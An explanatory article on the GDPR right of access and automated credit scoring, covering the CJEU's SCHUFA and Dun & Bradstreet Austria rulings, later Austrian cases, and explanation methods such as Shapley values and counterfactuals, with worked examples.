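# The right of access to personal data, and whether it works for algorithmic systems

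## What the right of access gives a person

The right of access to personal data is a person's legal right to ask an organisation whether it holds data about them, to receive a copy of those data and to learn what the organisation does with them. In the European Union (EU), this right is set out in Article 15 of the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, which has applied since May 2018. The United Kingdom kept the regulation after leaving the EU and now has its own amended version. Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, such as a home address or a credit score with a name attached. Lawyers call that person the data subject and the organisation the controller. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *The Right of Access* describes controllers as "those who decide how and why data are processed". A message invoking Article 15 is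 called an access request, a subject access request (SAR) or a data subject access request (DSAR).

Lawmakers first wrote these rules for files that clerks read. Today the same data often feed a system that ranks people or predicts what they will do. The legal term for this is profiling, which means any automated use of personal data to evaluate a person or predict something about them, such as their performance at work or their reliability. The resulting scores, labels and predictions are inferred data, as opposed to data the person supplied.

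Recital 63, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, gives the right a modest purpose, which is to let people "be aware of, and verify, the lawfulness of the processing". Access also helps people use other rights, since someone who does not know what a bank has on file can hardly ask it to correct an error (Article 16) or delete a record (Article 17). Many scholars tie the right to individual control over one's own data, but Mahieu (2021), in *The Right of Access to Personal Data*, found little support for that reading among the theorists of the 1960s and 1970s. He found two other justifications in their work. The American scholars Alan Westin and Michael Baker treated access as due process, because it exposes error and bias and lets people take part in decisions about them. The Italian scholar Stefano Rodotà wanted access, and especially its collective use, as a counterweight to whoever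 accumulates the data. Due process requires that an applicant can understand and contest an algorithmic system's decision about them, while Rodotà's view points towards examining how the system treats everybody.

Mahieu notes that every major data protection regime has included the right of access from the start. The final text of France's law of the late 1970s, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), gave everyone the right to know and contest the information and reasoning used in automated processing whose results were invoked against them. It also barred public bodies and companies from judging a person's behaviour solely on an automated profile. The European Union (1995) then set a common standard with its Data Protection Directive, which required member states to guarantee access, including knowledge of the logic behind automatic processing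 "at least" for automated decisions. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights lists access in Article 8(2), and the GDPR, which replaced the directive, kept the "at least" wording. The French text was broader than today's European text in one respect, because the right to know the reasoning did not depend on how much of the decision a machine had made.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a woman called Leila applies for an €8,000 loan on a bank's website and is refused within seconds. She wants to know why, so she decides to ask the bank for her personal data. She doesn't need a lawyer or a special form, and she doesn't have to give a reason. *7+1 tips on how to make the most out of your DSAR*, a 2020 guide based on the campaign group Privacy International's own experience of sending requests, says that even a comment on the company's social media page will do. It still recommends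 writing, with a clear subject line, and keeping copies of everything for a possible complaint. It also advises asking for more than the data, because the raw copy can be hard to interpret without the accompanying information.

Leila e-mails the bank on 3 March. The bank has to work out which records are hers and whether the e-mail really came from her. Under Article 12(6), it may ask for further proof of identity only if it has reasonable doubts. *Right of access* (2025), a plain-language summary from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of Europe's regulators, adds that a controller may not request more personal data than it needs for the check. A bank that demanded a passport scan from a customer writing through her logged-in account would have to justify the demand.

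The bank must answer without undue delay, and by 3 April at the latest, one month after receipt. If the request is complex, or the bank faces many of them, it can take two more months, until 3 June, but it must tell Leila so by 3 April and give its reasons. If it refuses the request, it must explain why by 3 April and tell her that she can complain or go to court. The first copy is free, however much it costs to produce, though a controller may charge for or refuse a request that it can prove is manifestly unfounded or excessive. The current UK version of Article 15, *Right of access by the data subject*, is slightly less strict and entitles a person only to what the controller can provide after "a reasonable and proportionate search".

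The answer may come by e-mail or post. The EDPB also accepts data exports, which are files that users download themselves with a company's standard tool. Whatever the format, Article 12(1) requires clear and plain language.

If the bank hasn't replied by the end of 3 April, or its reply looks incomplete, European Union law allows Leila to complain to a regulator, sue the bank, or do both. She can complain free of charge to a supervisory authority, the public regulator for data protection, in the country where she lives or works or where the breach took place. The authority can demand from the bank all the information it needs, order it to answer the request and fine it. If the authority doesn't update her within three months, she can take it to court. She can sue the bank under Article 79, and claim compensation under Article 82 if the breach caused her damage.

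### What the reply has to contain

The bank must first confirm whether it processes data about Leila. If it does, it must give her a copy of the data, and the EDPB rules out sending "just summaries". The European Commission's slides *Personal data access under the GDPR* (2023) say the copy must reproduce the data "fully and faithfully". The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose reading of the GDPR binds national courts, has held that people can have extracts or entire documents where they need them to exercise their rights effectively. Mondaq's *Some useful clarifications on right of access under GDPR* concludes from this that a controller does not always have to hand over the underlying document. The bank may therefore withhold an internal memo on Leila's application, but it must give her the personal data in it.

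Along with the copy of her data, the bank must tell Leila its purposes for using the data, the categories of data, the recipients, and how long it will keep the data or how it decides that. Custers and Vrabec (2024) report in *Tell me something new* that, under CJEU case law, a person who asks can have the recipients' actual names. If the bank obtained data from someone other than Leila, it must pass on what it knows about the source. For a loan applicant, information about the source may be the most useful part of the reply, since it can lead to a credit agency, to which she can send a second request. The bank must also remind her of her rights to correction, erasure and complaint.

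Article 15(1)(h), the last item on the list, matters most for algorithms because it is the only part of Article 15 that concerns how a system turns data into a result. The rest covers what an organisation holds and where the data go. Under point (h), if a decision was automated in the sense of Article 22, the controller must disclose that fact and supply "meaningful information about the logic involved", together with the significance and expected consequences for the person.

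The right of access has two sets of limits. Under Article 15(4), the copy must not harm the rights and freedoms of others, which include trade secrets under recital 63. The recital also states that these concerns should not lead a controller to withhold everything, so the controller should normally black out passages and send the rest. Article 23 allows governments to restrict the right by legislation for purposes such as national security, taxation and crime prevention, which can affect anyone who asks a public body about a fraud model.

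### Which decisions count as solely automated

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Recital 71 gives the example of an online credit application that is refused automatically, as Leila's was. The ban has wide exceptions. A controller may automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if national or EU law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. If the controller relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person have a human intervene, state their view and contest the decision.

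Much therefore depends on the word "solely", which regulators read as "without meaningful human involvement". Article 22 still applies if an employee merely clicks "confirm" on every refusal. But if a loan officer at Leila's bank weighs the score against other things and sometimes overrules it, Article 22 does not apply, and the bank has no firm duty to explain the logic. The phrase "at least in those cases" leaves some room for argument. Custers and Vrabec take it to mean that controllers should preferably explain other profiling too, but Leila cannot enforce a preference. Oddly, adding a human to the process can leave the applicant with less right to know how the score was produced.

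Credit scoring is further complicated because one firm often calculates the score and another decides whether to lend. The case note *OQ v Land Hessen* describes an arrangement in which an agency sells a probability value to a lender, which also considers other factors but usually refuses credit when the value is low. The agency could then claim that it made no decision, while the lender could claim that it didn't know the formula. In December 2023, the CJEU largely resolved this problem in the case on the German agency SCHUFA, when it held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

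### How access differs from privacy notices and portability

People often encounter the rights to notice in Articles 13 and 14 before the right of access. These articles require controllers to inform people without being asked, at the moment of collection if the data come from the person and within a month at most if they come from elsewhere. A privacy notice has much the same headings as an access reply, and must also cover the logic involved in solely automated decisions, but it contains none of the person's data and is typically the same for every customer. Custers and Vrabec describe notice as procedural information, mostly for the stage before processing starts, and access as the substance of what the controller actually processes. The EDPB accordingly wants the information in an access reply updated and tailored to the request, so a link to the bank's privacy policy does not answer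 Leila's request.

The right to portability, under Article 20, lets a person obtain their data in a machine-readable file and pass it to a competitor. It applies only where the processing is automated and rests on consent or a contract, and it covers only data the person "has provided". Custers and Vrabec read that wording as probably excluding inferred data, so Leila could take her application form to another bank, but most likely not her score. Portability is easy to confuse with the right of access because a company may offer one download button for both, and a file that satisfies Article 20 can look complete while lacking everything the company inferred.

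### Four things a person may want to know

Leila's question, why the bank refused her, breaks down into four, and the law treats each of them differently.

She may want the data that went into the scoring model. Her file might show her declared income, her postcode and a phone bill that a credit agency lists as unpaid although she paid it. Article 15 plainly covers all of this, whether she supplied the data or the bank bought them. But a copy of the file does not by itself show which entries the model used, which may be only nine of the forty facts the bank holds about her.

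The second thing is the inferred data the system produced, say a score of 412 and the label "high risk". The text is less explicit here, and the interests at stake are stronger. In favour of access, Custers and Vrabec point to recital 63, which lists diagnoses and doctors' assessments among the data a patient may see, even though the doctor generates them. The Open Rights Group's *ICO consultation on Right of Access Guidance*, a submission by a British digital rights group, adds that the CJEU has counted opinions and assessments as personal data if they relate to the person, and that the limits on explaining a system's logic do not affect whether she can see its result. On the other side, the CJEU ruled in 2014 that the legal analysis in an immigration file was not itself personal data, though in 2017 it accepted that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers were. When the EDPB's draft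 guidelines listed inferred data, such as those used to assign a credit score, among the things to hand over, the banking federation EBF objected that sharing them posed serious risks to its members. The better view is that a score attached to Leila's name is her personal data and belongs in the reply, unless the bank can show that disclosing it would harm someone else's rights. She may still be unable to have the score changed, as Custers and Vrabec conclude that the right to rectification does not extend to inferred data.

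Third, she may want to know how the model got from her data to 412. A counterfactual explanation could help by telling her what would have had to be different for the decision to change, for instance that the bank would have approved the loan if her monthly debt payments had been €150 lower. Only point (h) covers this, and it imposes a firm duty only for solely automated decisions. The phrase "meaningful information" does not specify how much a controller must reveal. Scholars disputed for years whether it created a right to an explanation, until the CJEU confirmed in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that it does.

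Finally, Leila may suspect that the bank treats her neighbourhood worse than others. To check, she would need to know how it scored applicants with similar finances and a different postcode. Article 15 does not give her access to those scores, because it covers only data "concerning him or her", and other applicants' scores are their own personal data, which the bank has to protect. It also does not cover aggregate figures, such as the bank's approval rate for a postcode, because they are not about a particular person. Custers and Vrabec give the example that 55% of teenagers are gamers, which becomes personal data only when somebody applies it to a particular teenager. Under the GDPR, Leila could still find other rejected applicants, persuade each of them to send a request and compare the replies, which is close to the collective use that Rodotà had in mind. But she would have to organise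 this herself, and the people she most needs for the comparison, those who got the loan, have little reason to send a request.

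## A refused phone contract and the right to an explanation of a credit score

An Austrian woman, called CK in the court papers, had much the same experience as the fictional Leila, but over a far smaller sum. She wanted to take out or extend a mobile phone contract at €10 a month, and the operator refused because an automated credit check had found her finances too weak. Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), a credit bureau that sells assessments of how likely people are to pay, had provided the check. According to the SAFE Finance Blog, CK asked D&B about her score and received one that showed excellent creditworthiness.

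This made the refusal harder to understand. Either the operator had turned away a customer with a good score, or D&B had sent CK a different score from the one it sold to the operator. She could find out only if D&B had to explain how it reached its result. Lawyers had been arguing about whether the GDPR required such explanations since before it took effect.

### Whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation

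The argument began because Recital 71 mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached", but the binding list of safeguards in Article 22(3) leaves it out. Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot create duties on their own. The closest binding wording is "meaningful information about the logic involved", which appears in the notice duties of Articles 13 and 14 and in Article 15.

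In *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision Making and a "Right to Explanation"*, Goodman and Flaxman (2017) read the "logic involved" wording together with the safeguards for automated decisions and concluded that the law would in effect create a right to explanation. They thought an adequate explanation would at least have to tell people how a model's inputs relate to its predictions.

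Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) replied in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* that the GDPR guarantees only an explanation of how a system works in general, not of why it produced a particular decision. The European Parliament had proposed putting a right to explanation in the binding article, but the final text has it only in the recital, which suggested to them that the legislators left it out of the article on purpose. They also argued that a company gives notice under Articles 13 and 14 before it has decided anything, so the notice can only describe the system. Article 15 uses the same wording as those articles and refers to "envisaged" consequences, so they gave it the same meaning.

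Selbst and Powles (2017) defended the right in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*. They placed it in Articles 13 to 15 and argued that for information to be "meaningful" to a person without technical training, it must at least allow them to use their other rights, such as the right to contest a decision. They also doubted that explaining how a model works can be clearly separated from explaining a particular result, since somebody who knows how the model works and which data went in can often work out why it gave that result. On this view, recital 71 doesn't need to be binding, because it only helps to interpret a binding article.

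The drafting history was the best argument against a right to an explanation. The argument from timing was weaker, because a person can send an access request at any time, including after a refusal, when there is a decision to explain.

### Five years after a two-week deadline

CK complained about D&B's odd reply to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about the logic behind her score. D&B appealed to the Federal Administrative Court, arguing that a trade secret allowed it to withhold anything beyond what she already had, which was the score and a statement that D&B had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". On 23 October 2019 the court found this insufficient and gave D&B two weeks to explain the logic or give adequate reasons why it could not, according to a later case history by Vienna's administrative court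 (Verwaltungsgericht Wien, 2022).

The ruling became final and D&B told CK nothing more. She asked the City of Vienna, which enforces such rulings, to act. On 13 January 2020 it refused, saying D&B had already told her enough. The Vienna court thought the city had no power to decide this, because an enforcement body must carry out a final judgment and may not reconsider it. The court therefore had to write the enforcement order itself, with a daily penalty for as long as D&B failed to comply.

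That turned out to be difficult. An Austrian enforcement order must leave no doubt about what the losing party has to do, and the 2019 ruling had merely repeated the GDPR's phrase. The court appointed a university professor as its expert, whose report arrived on 3 February 2022. He wanted D&B to disclose four things:

- the data about CK that it had turned into factors, such as her date of birth, address and sex
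- the formula that produced the score
- the value it had given her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data earn the same value, which would show, for instance, at what age her value for age would have changed

The expert also wanted a way to catch a false answer. D&B would have to list every score it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, with a minimum of 100. It would have to show its full workings for all of them or, if the court preferred, for a sample of at least 25. If doubts remained, a specialist would get access to its systems. There was reason to distrust D&B, since the Verwaltungsgericht Wien considered it highly probable that the information the company had given the authority and the first court was untrue.

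The Vienna court sent its questions to the CJEU on 11 February 2022. The CJEU put the case on hold that December to decide the SCHUFA case first, resumed it in February 2024 and gave judgment on 27 February 2025. That was five years and four months after D&B received its two-week deadline, and CK had waited longer, although the judgment does not date her first request. As far as the judgment records, D&B had given her only a score that the Vienna court did not believe and one remark about weighting. The case then went back to the Vienna court to decide what D&B must tell her.

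### When the score is the decision

CK would have had a weaker case without the ruling that the CJEU waited for. The duty to explain applies only to whoever makes an automated decision, and the operator, not D&B, had refused her the contract.

The German case had started in a similar way. According to GRC World Forums, a person complained about SCHUFA to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse. The authority sided with the bureau, so the person took both to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the matter to the CJEU. In slides for a German law conference, Blasek (2025) diagrammed the gap between bank and bureau, in which the applicant gets only general remarks on how scores are produced. German law had made this worse, because in 2014, under the rules before the GDPR, Germany's Federal Court of Justice treated the score formula, the weights and the choice of comparison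 groups as trade secrets that outweighed a consumer's interest in transparency, as Blasek notes.

The CJEU solved this problem by reading the word "decision" broadly. Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), summarises the reasoning in a later case: the GDPR does not define the word, so a court must look to the law's aims, which support including any act that can affect a person in one of many ways. Calculating the probability that someone will pay is such an act, provided that the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it to start, carry out or end a contract. The duty to explain the score therefore now falls on the bureau, which knows how it was calculated.

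The ruling also had a harsher consequence for bureaus. The ban in Article 22(1) applies whether or not anyone invokes it, so a bureau whose scores drive other companies' decisions needs one of the exceptions. The contract exception, which a lender can often use, is little help to a bureau that has no contract with the people it scores.

However, whether a company draws strongly on a score depends on its internal process, which the applicant cannot see. National courts have since disagreed about how much she has to show.

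### What D&B has to explain

In CK's case the CJEU began by comparing translations of Article 15(1)(h). The Dutch version refers to useful information, the Romanian to relevant information, and the Spanish and Polish to significant information. The Czech version uses a word for procedure where the English has "logic", and the Polish uses one for principles. The judges treated these meanings as complementary and combined them. A person can therefore demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to turn their data into a specific result, such as a credit profile.

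The CJEU then considered the purpose of the information. People have a right to state their view on an automated decision and to contest it, and they can't do this properly without understanding the reasons for it. The court derived "a genuine right to an explanation" from this purpose and from recital 71. The right covers how the mechanism works and the result it produced in the person's own case.

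The judgment settles most of the old dispute, largely in favour of Selbst and Powles. The right comes from the binding words of Article 15, and the recital helps to interpret them. The right covers the individual result, which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had excluded, and the court did not use the drafting history they relied on. Before the judges ruled, the CJEU's independent adviser on the case, Advocate General Jean Richard de la Tour, had proposed an answer that cited all three papers. He wrote that the phrase must be "understood functionally", as Selbst and Powles had also said.

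The CJEU next held that a controller does not comply by sending "a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm", or by describing every step of the process in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible. The person must be able to understand which of their data the system used, and the system's complexity does not excuse the controller from this duty.

An applicant is entitled to an explanation she isn't overwhelmed by, but she can't insist on seeing the mathematics behind her score. The Advocate General expressly said that controllers need not disclose algorithms that a person without technical expertise could not follow, though they may do so voluntarily if they also explain them. But even if CK couldn't understand a formula, she could show it to a consumer group or to an expert like the one in Vienna, who wanted it so that somebody could check D&B's answer. A formula can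 be good evidence even when it is a poor explanation, and the judgment is mainly about explanation.

The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation. In an invented example, D&B might tell CK that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two years longer. She could then check the date D&B had on file and argue that moving house is no sign of bad debts. But the CJEU wrote only that the Vienna court "could" find such information sufficient, and it gave no rule for choosing which changes to report when many different ones might have changed the result.

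Under the judgment, if D&B produced another profile for the phone operator, CK can demand it as her personal data. D&B must also explain how it arrived at that profile and why it differs from the favourable score it sent her.

It is less clear how she could tell whether this second answer was true. The Vienna court had asked whether information is "meaningful" only if the person can verify it. The Advocate General largely agreed. He wanted the explanation to include the criteria and their weighting, and to be complete enough to reveal an "objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between method and result. The judges adopted neither wording. They pointed out that people can use the ordinary copy of their data to check its accuracy, and they required an explanation of the principles "actually" applied. An untrue explanation therefore breaks the law, but CK may be unable to detect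 one. The judgment also does not settle whether a bureau must reveal how much each factor counted.

### Trade secrets, one case at a time

D&B had argued throughout that its algorithm was a trade secret. EU law defines a trade secret as information that is not generally known in the trade, has commercial value because it is secret, and is held by someone who takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. According to the Vienna court, Austria's Supreme Court already regarded profiling algorithms as trade secrets. Paragraph 4(6) of the Austrian data protection act excluded the right of access "as a rule" when an answer would compromise a business or trade secret of the controller or anyone else.

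The CJEU held that Austria may not apply this rule to requests under Article 15(1)(h). The GDPR allows states to restrict access to protect other people's rights, but the restriction must respect the essence of the right and be necessary and proportionate. Necessity and proportionality depend on what the person needs to know and what the company would lose, which vary from case to case, so a legislature cannot fix the result beforehand. The words "as a rule" arguably left some room for exceptions, but they made refusal the default, which is hard to reconcile with recital 63.

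The CJEU prescribed a procedure in place of the exclusion, borrowing it from its 2023 judgment on personal data in court proceedings. A controller that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data must give the disputed material to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much, if any, the person may see. The procedure suits the expert's list of comparison cases, because CK has no claim to 100 strangers' scores but a judge could examine them to check whether D&B had described its method truthfully.

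The CJEU's Advocate General expected few conflicts of this kind, because controllers do not have to disclose the algorithm, which is the most secret part. His reasoning is convincing for the formula but less so for the weights, which he himself wanted controllers to describe and which the German court had protected in 2014. A rule that weights always stay secret is hard to reconcile with judging each case on its facts.

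The procedure has drawbacks that the Vienna court foresaw. Applicants who never see the material cannot dispute it and have to trust the authority to notice anything wrong. The judgment also doesn't specify when the controller must hand the material over to the authority. If a credit bureau can wait for a complaint before doing so, it can still answer an access request by invoking secrecy, and no outsider will review that claim unless the applicant takes the matter further.

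### What credit bureaus have had to disclose since

On 11 March 2025, twelve days after the judgment, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025) wrote to the trade body for Austria's credit bureaus to alert it to the ruling. The first detailed application of the judgment came on 25 September, in a case against the bureau KSV1870 and an energy supplier.

In October 2023 an agent applied to the supplier, Unsere Wasserkraft, for electricity and gas on a man's behalf. Within a minute the man received a welcome e-mail and then a refusal on credit grounds. He said the supplier's computer had fetched a score of 403 from the credit agency KSV1870. Higher scores mean greater risk, and the authority found signs that the supplier automatically refused anyone at 400 or above. The man sent access requests to both companies. KSV1870 replied with a list of variables and said that each could have a positive, negative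 or neutral effect on the score.

The Datenschutzbehörde called this trivial, since no other effect is conceivable. The few more specific remarks were no better, because anybody can guess that unpaid bills lower a credit rating and that owning property raises it. The authority gave KSV1870 four weeks to tell the man, in terms an average person can understand, which of his data it had used, the mathematical and statistical principles behind the score, how much each input mattered and in what way, and how the score could affect a contract. The order goes further than the CJEU's judgment strictly requires, particularly on the importance of each input. KSV1870 had pleaded trade secrecy, but in its reasoning on the access claim the authority didn't discuss the plea or carry out the weighing that the CJEU prescribed, which may give KSV1870 grounds for a challenge. KSV1870 had four weeks to appeal,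 and an appeal would suspend the order.

Only the phone supplier qualified for an exception to the ban in Article 22. The authority therefore prohibited KSV1870 from calculating scores about the man for automated decisions without his consent. noyb, the privacy group that represented him, hoped this would help to end illegal practices across the industry, though the prohibition protects only him. The supplier's refusal was lawful. It received at least 6,000 applications a month, and the authority calculated that checking each one manually for half an hour would take 3,000 hours a month, the work of about 18 full-time employees. The authority accepted that automation was therefore necessary for entering into contracts. The supplier still had to explain its decision, and referring the man to the bureau's list was not an explanation. Both companies now owed him one, whereas in Blasek's diagram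 neither gave one.

After the man wrote to KSV1870, it reviewed his score by hand and improved it. By then he had signed a more expensive contract with another phone company.

His case was unusually easy to prove, because the refusal came within a minute and named the bureau. Many people cannot point to any such event, and Austria's highest administrative court requires one. In one case, a man asked a bureau for his data in April 2021, two years after a mail-order company had looked up his score. The lower court ruled in his favour, finding that a bad score could lead such a company to automatically refuse payment by invoice or instalments. In June 2026 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) overturned that ruling because the lower court had not established that anyone had actually taken an automated decision about him, or what effect it had. The court held that it is not enough that a score might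 have been decisive, as it had in several rulings since December 2025.

This follows the wording of Article 15(1)(h), but the applicant has to show that another company made a decision about him and drew strongly on the score, and that company holds the evidence. Someone who wants to understand their score before applying for a loan can ask for the score but cannot demand an explanation of it.

In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), the German regional court LG Bayreuth held that if a company pays for a credit bureau's services, a judge may presume that the score strongly influenced the company's decision, unless someone proves otherwise. The presumption is sensible, because companies seldom pay for scores they mean to ignore. It makes the link between score and decision easier to prove, but an applicant before the Austrian court would still have to show that there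 had been a decision.

The difference matters to bureaus because one that can present its score as a mere recommendation escapes both the ban and the duty to explain. heise online's *Schufa ruling sets a precedent* reported that KSV1870 still maintained after the SCHUFA judgment that its probabilities have no significant influence on its customers' decisions. KSV1870's contracts require customers to guarantee that they comply with data protection law and to indemnify the bureau if they do not.

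In another Austrian dispute, which did not involve a refusal, the Bundesverwaltungsgericht (Federal Administrative Court) had suspended a complaint against a credit bureau until the CJEU decided CK's case. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* appears to cover the same dispute. It reports that the bureau had claimed to hold no specific scoring data on the complainant, but the proceedings revealed that it had sent companies scores of 2.02 and 2 in 2016 and 2018, which meant very good creditworthiness. The court gave the bureau four weeks to explain its logic. Under the Verwaltungsgerichtshof's approach, such an order would require proof of a harmful decision, which a person with very good scores is unlikely to have.

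Controllers can also gain from answering late. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2025) confirmed in December that information supplied during an appeal can leave the court with nothing to decide. In the case before it, the appeal went ahead because the data protection authority objected that the new answer was still incomplete. An applicant without the authority's support would have to spot any gaps alone.

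German law may change as well. *Verbrauchergerechtes Bonitäts-Scoring*, a paper by the federation of German consumer organisations (Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband), describes a lively debate on reforming the scoring rules since the SCHUFA judgment. It also reports that consumers who contacted credit bureaus sometimes found the exchange unhelpful. The CJEU may soon have to consider the subject again, since Kellner and Legath (2025), in *Vorabentscheidungsersuchen zum automatischen Scoring (Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung)*, reported another reference on automated credit scoring in December 2025.

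## What an explanation of one machine-learning decision can contain

The CJEU ruled out a bare formula and suggested that a counterfactual explanation might be enough, but it did not require a particular form. A controller can supply five kinds of material: the person's data, a list of the factors that affected the decision, a figure for how much each factor mattered, a counterfactual explanation, or the model itself. An invented example shows how much these differ.

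Jonas applies to a bank that approves anyone who scores 575 or more. His file contains a missed payment and a recent change of address. The bank's model gives these scores to people who are otherwise like him:

| Missed payment | Recent move | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 600 | approved |
| yes | no | 580 | approved |
| no | yes | 590 | approved |
| yes | yes | 530 | refused |

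A copy of his data lets Jonas correct mistakes, such as a bill he paid that his phone company reported as missed. Like Leila's file, the copy does not show which entries the model used.

An applicant who gets a list of factors ("missed payment, recent move") knows which entries to check first and can object to the use of a factor. He still can't tell whether either factor was decisive, because another applicant who lost two points for each would get the same list.

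The bank could add that the missed payment lowered his score by 40 points and the move lowered it by 30, which would let him contest the weights as well. Or it could tell him that it would have approved the loan if he had not missed the payment. He would then know that correcting this one entry is enough.

Finally, the bank could hand over the model. In this example, Jonas could use the four rows to work out every other answer and tell if the bank had lied. With a real model, he would need someone to run it for him, much as the Vienna court needed a professor.

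### Where the 40 and 30 points come from

The effect of the missed payment depends on whether Jonas has moved. It lowers his score by 20 points if he has not (600 to 580) and by 60 if he has (590 to 530). Shapley values, which game theorists developed for dividing the revenue of a joint venture, give each factor a single number by averaging its effect over every order in which the factors could be added.

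The calculation starts from 600. If the missed payment is counted first, it takes off 20 points and the move then takes off 50. If the move is counted first, it takes off 10 and the missed payment then takes off 60. The missed payment's average is (20 + 60) / 2 = 40, and the move's is (10 + 50) / 2 = 30. Together they make 70, the gap between 600 and Jonas's 530.

In general, let $N$ be the set of all $n$ features and $v(S)$ the model's output when only the features in the subset $S$ have the applicant's values. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

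$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the change from adding feature $i$ to the features in $S$. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly those features come before $i$, which is one half for each of Jonas's two cases. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) built the popular method SHAP on this idea and proved that only one solution within a class of additive explanations has a certain set of desirable properties.

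That uniqueness holds only after somebody has chosen $v$, and different choices give different answers that are all mathematically correct. Suppose the bank compares Jonas with a typical customer who has also just moved. The starting point is then 590, and the missed payment gets the blame for all 60 points lost. If the bank instead explains the yes-or-no decision, each factor gets half the blame, because neither alone would have led to a refusal.

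### Counterfactual explanations

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed counterfactuals to give people more useful explanations than they thought the GDPR required. Two of the three had argued in the same year that the regulation contained no right to an explanation. The paper suggested that controllers should offer counterfactuals for both favourable and unfavourable automated decisions, even if a human had taken part. Its authors wanted an explanation to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time, and thought it could do this without describing how the model works internally.

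They defined a counterfactual as a statement that a person received score $p$ because certain variables had certain values, and would have received score $p'$ if those variables had had other values and everything else had stayed the same. To find one, a program takes the person's record $x$, the model $f$ and the desired result $y'$, and looks for a nearby record $x'$:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,(f(x')-y')^2+d(x,x')$$

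The first term penalises records that miss the desired result, and the program raises $\lambda$ until the result is close enough. The second term is the distance between the two records. To calculate it, Wachter and colleagues suggested dividing the change in each feature by how much that feature usually varies, then adding up the results. This tends to produce explanations that change only a few features.

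For Jonas, this means finding the record nearest to his own that scores at least 575. Two candidates each differ from his record by one change. He would score 590 without the missed payment and 580 without the move, so either change would reverse the refusal.

The Shapley figures would have misled Jonas. Someone who reads "the missed payment lowered your score by 40 points" will probably add 40 to 530, get 570 and conclude that correcting the entry would not help, when it would bring him to 590. The 40 points are a fair share of the points lost, averaged over situations that include one Jonas isn't in, and they do not predict what would happen if he changed something. The counterfactual predicts that but contains no information about weights. If the bank mentioned only the move, he would not learn that the missed payment had counted at all.

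Wachter and colleagues recommended giving people several different counterfactuals, because a single one can be too narrow. For example, it may concern a true fact that the person can't change. If Jonas really missed the payment, he can't undo it, but he can wait until his move is no longer recent.

### Scorecards and models too large to read

Jonas's bank could have used a scorecard, which *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes as a linear model that gives each feature a positive or negative number of points. A card that deducted 20 points for a missed payment and 10 for a move would give Jonas 570. He would still be below the threshold, but the deductions would be the same for everybody and he could check the sum on paper. The Shapley values would also be 20 and 10 if measured from the same starting point, so no approximation would be needed.

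Germany's SCHUFA moved to a score of this kind in March 2026, twelve years after the Federal Court of Justice protected its old formula as a trade secret. According to the consumer finance site Biallo (2026), the new score uses twelve criteria, each worth a number of points. *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* (Fiedler, 2026) reports that consumers can see the criteria and calculate the result themselves. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), by the consumer federation vzbv, covers complaints about how transparent and comprehensible the new scoring is, and notes that SCHUFA holds data on about 68 million people, nearly every adult in the country.

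Many lenders prefer gradient-boosted trees, which add up the results of many small decision trees. Each tree may combine several features, and a model can contain hundreds of trees. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (Schwartz, Wang and Fang, 2025) points out that this makes it hard to say how much any one feature contributed. Neural networks are no easier to interpret. One that Wachter and colleagues built to predict law students' grades from only three inputs had 941 weights.

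The Shapley formula becomes impractical when a model has many features, because the number of subsets doubles with each one added. Schwartz and colleagues used loan data with 87 features, which have more than 10²⁶ subsets. SHAP software therefore uses shortcuts, including one for tree-based models. The main alternative, LIME, fits a simple model to records that resemble the applicant's and explains that model instead.

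### How far the methods agree

These tools can contradict each other, and 84% of the data scientists interviewed for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reported running into this in their daily work. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites measurements from the same research, which covered six methods and four benchmarks. For some methods that people treat as interchangeable, the median correlation between feature rankings was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

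Results for credit are similar. When *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compared SHAP and LIME on a credit-risk model, their lists of the ten most important features had eight in common, but the order differed considerably (a correlation of 0.43). LIME ranked home ownership first, while SHAP ranked it eleventh. A lender that used SHAP to tell customers its ten main factors would therefore leave out the one LIME ranked highest.

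On a well-known German credit dataset, *XALIGN* (2026) found more agreement. The methods gave similar patterns for the loan's length and size and the state of the applicant's current account. They diverged for some other values, which may happen where features interact or the training data includes few similar people. This is unfortunate for applicants with unusual files, who may most need an explanation.

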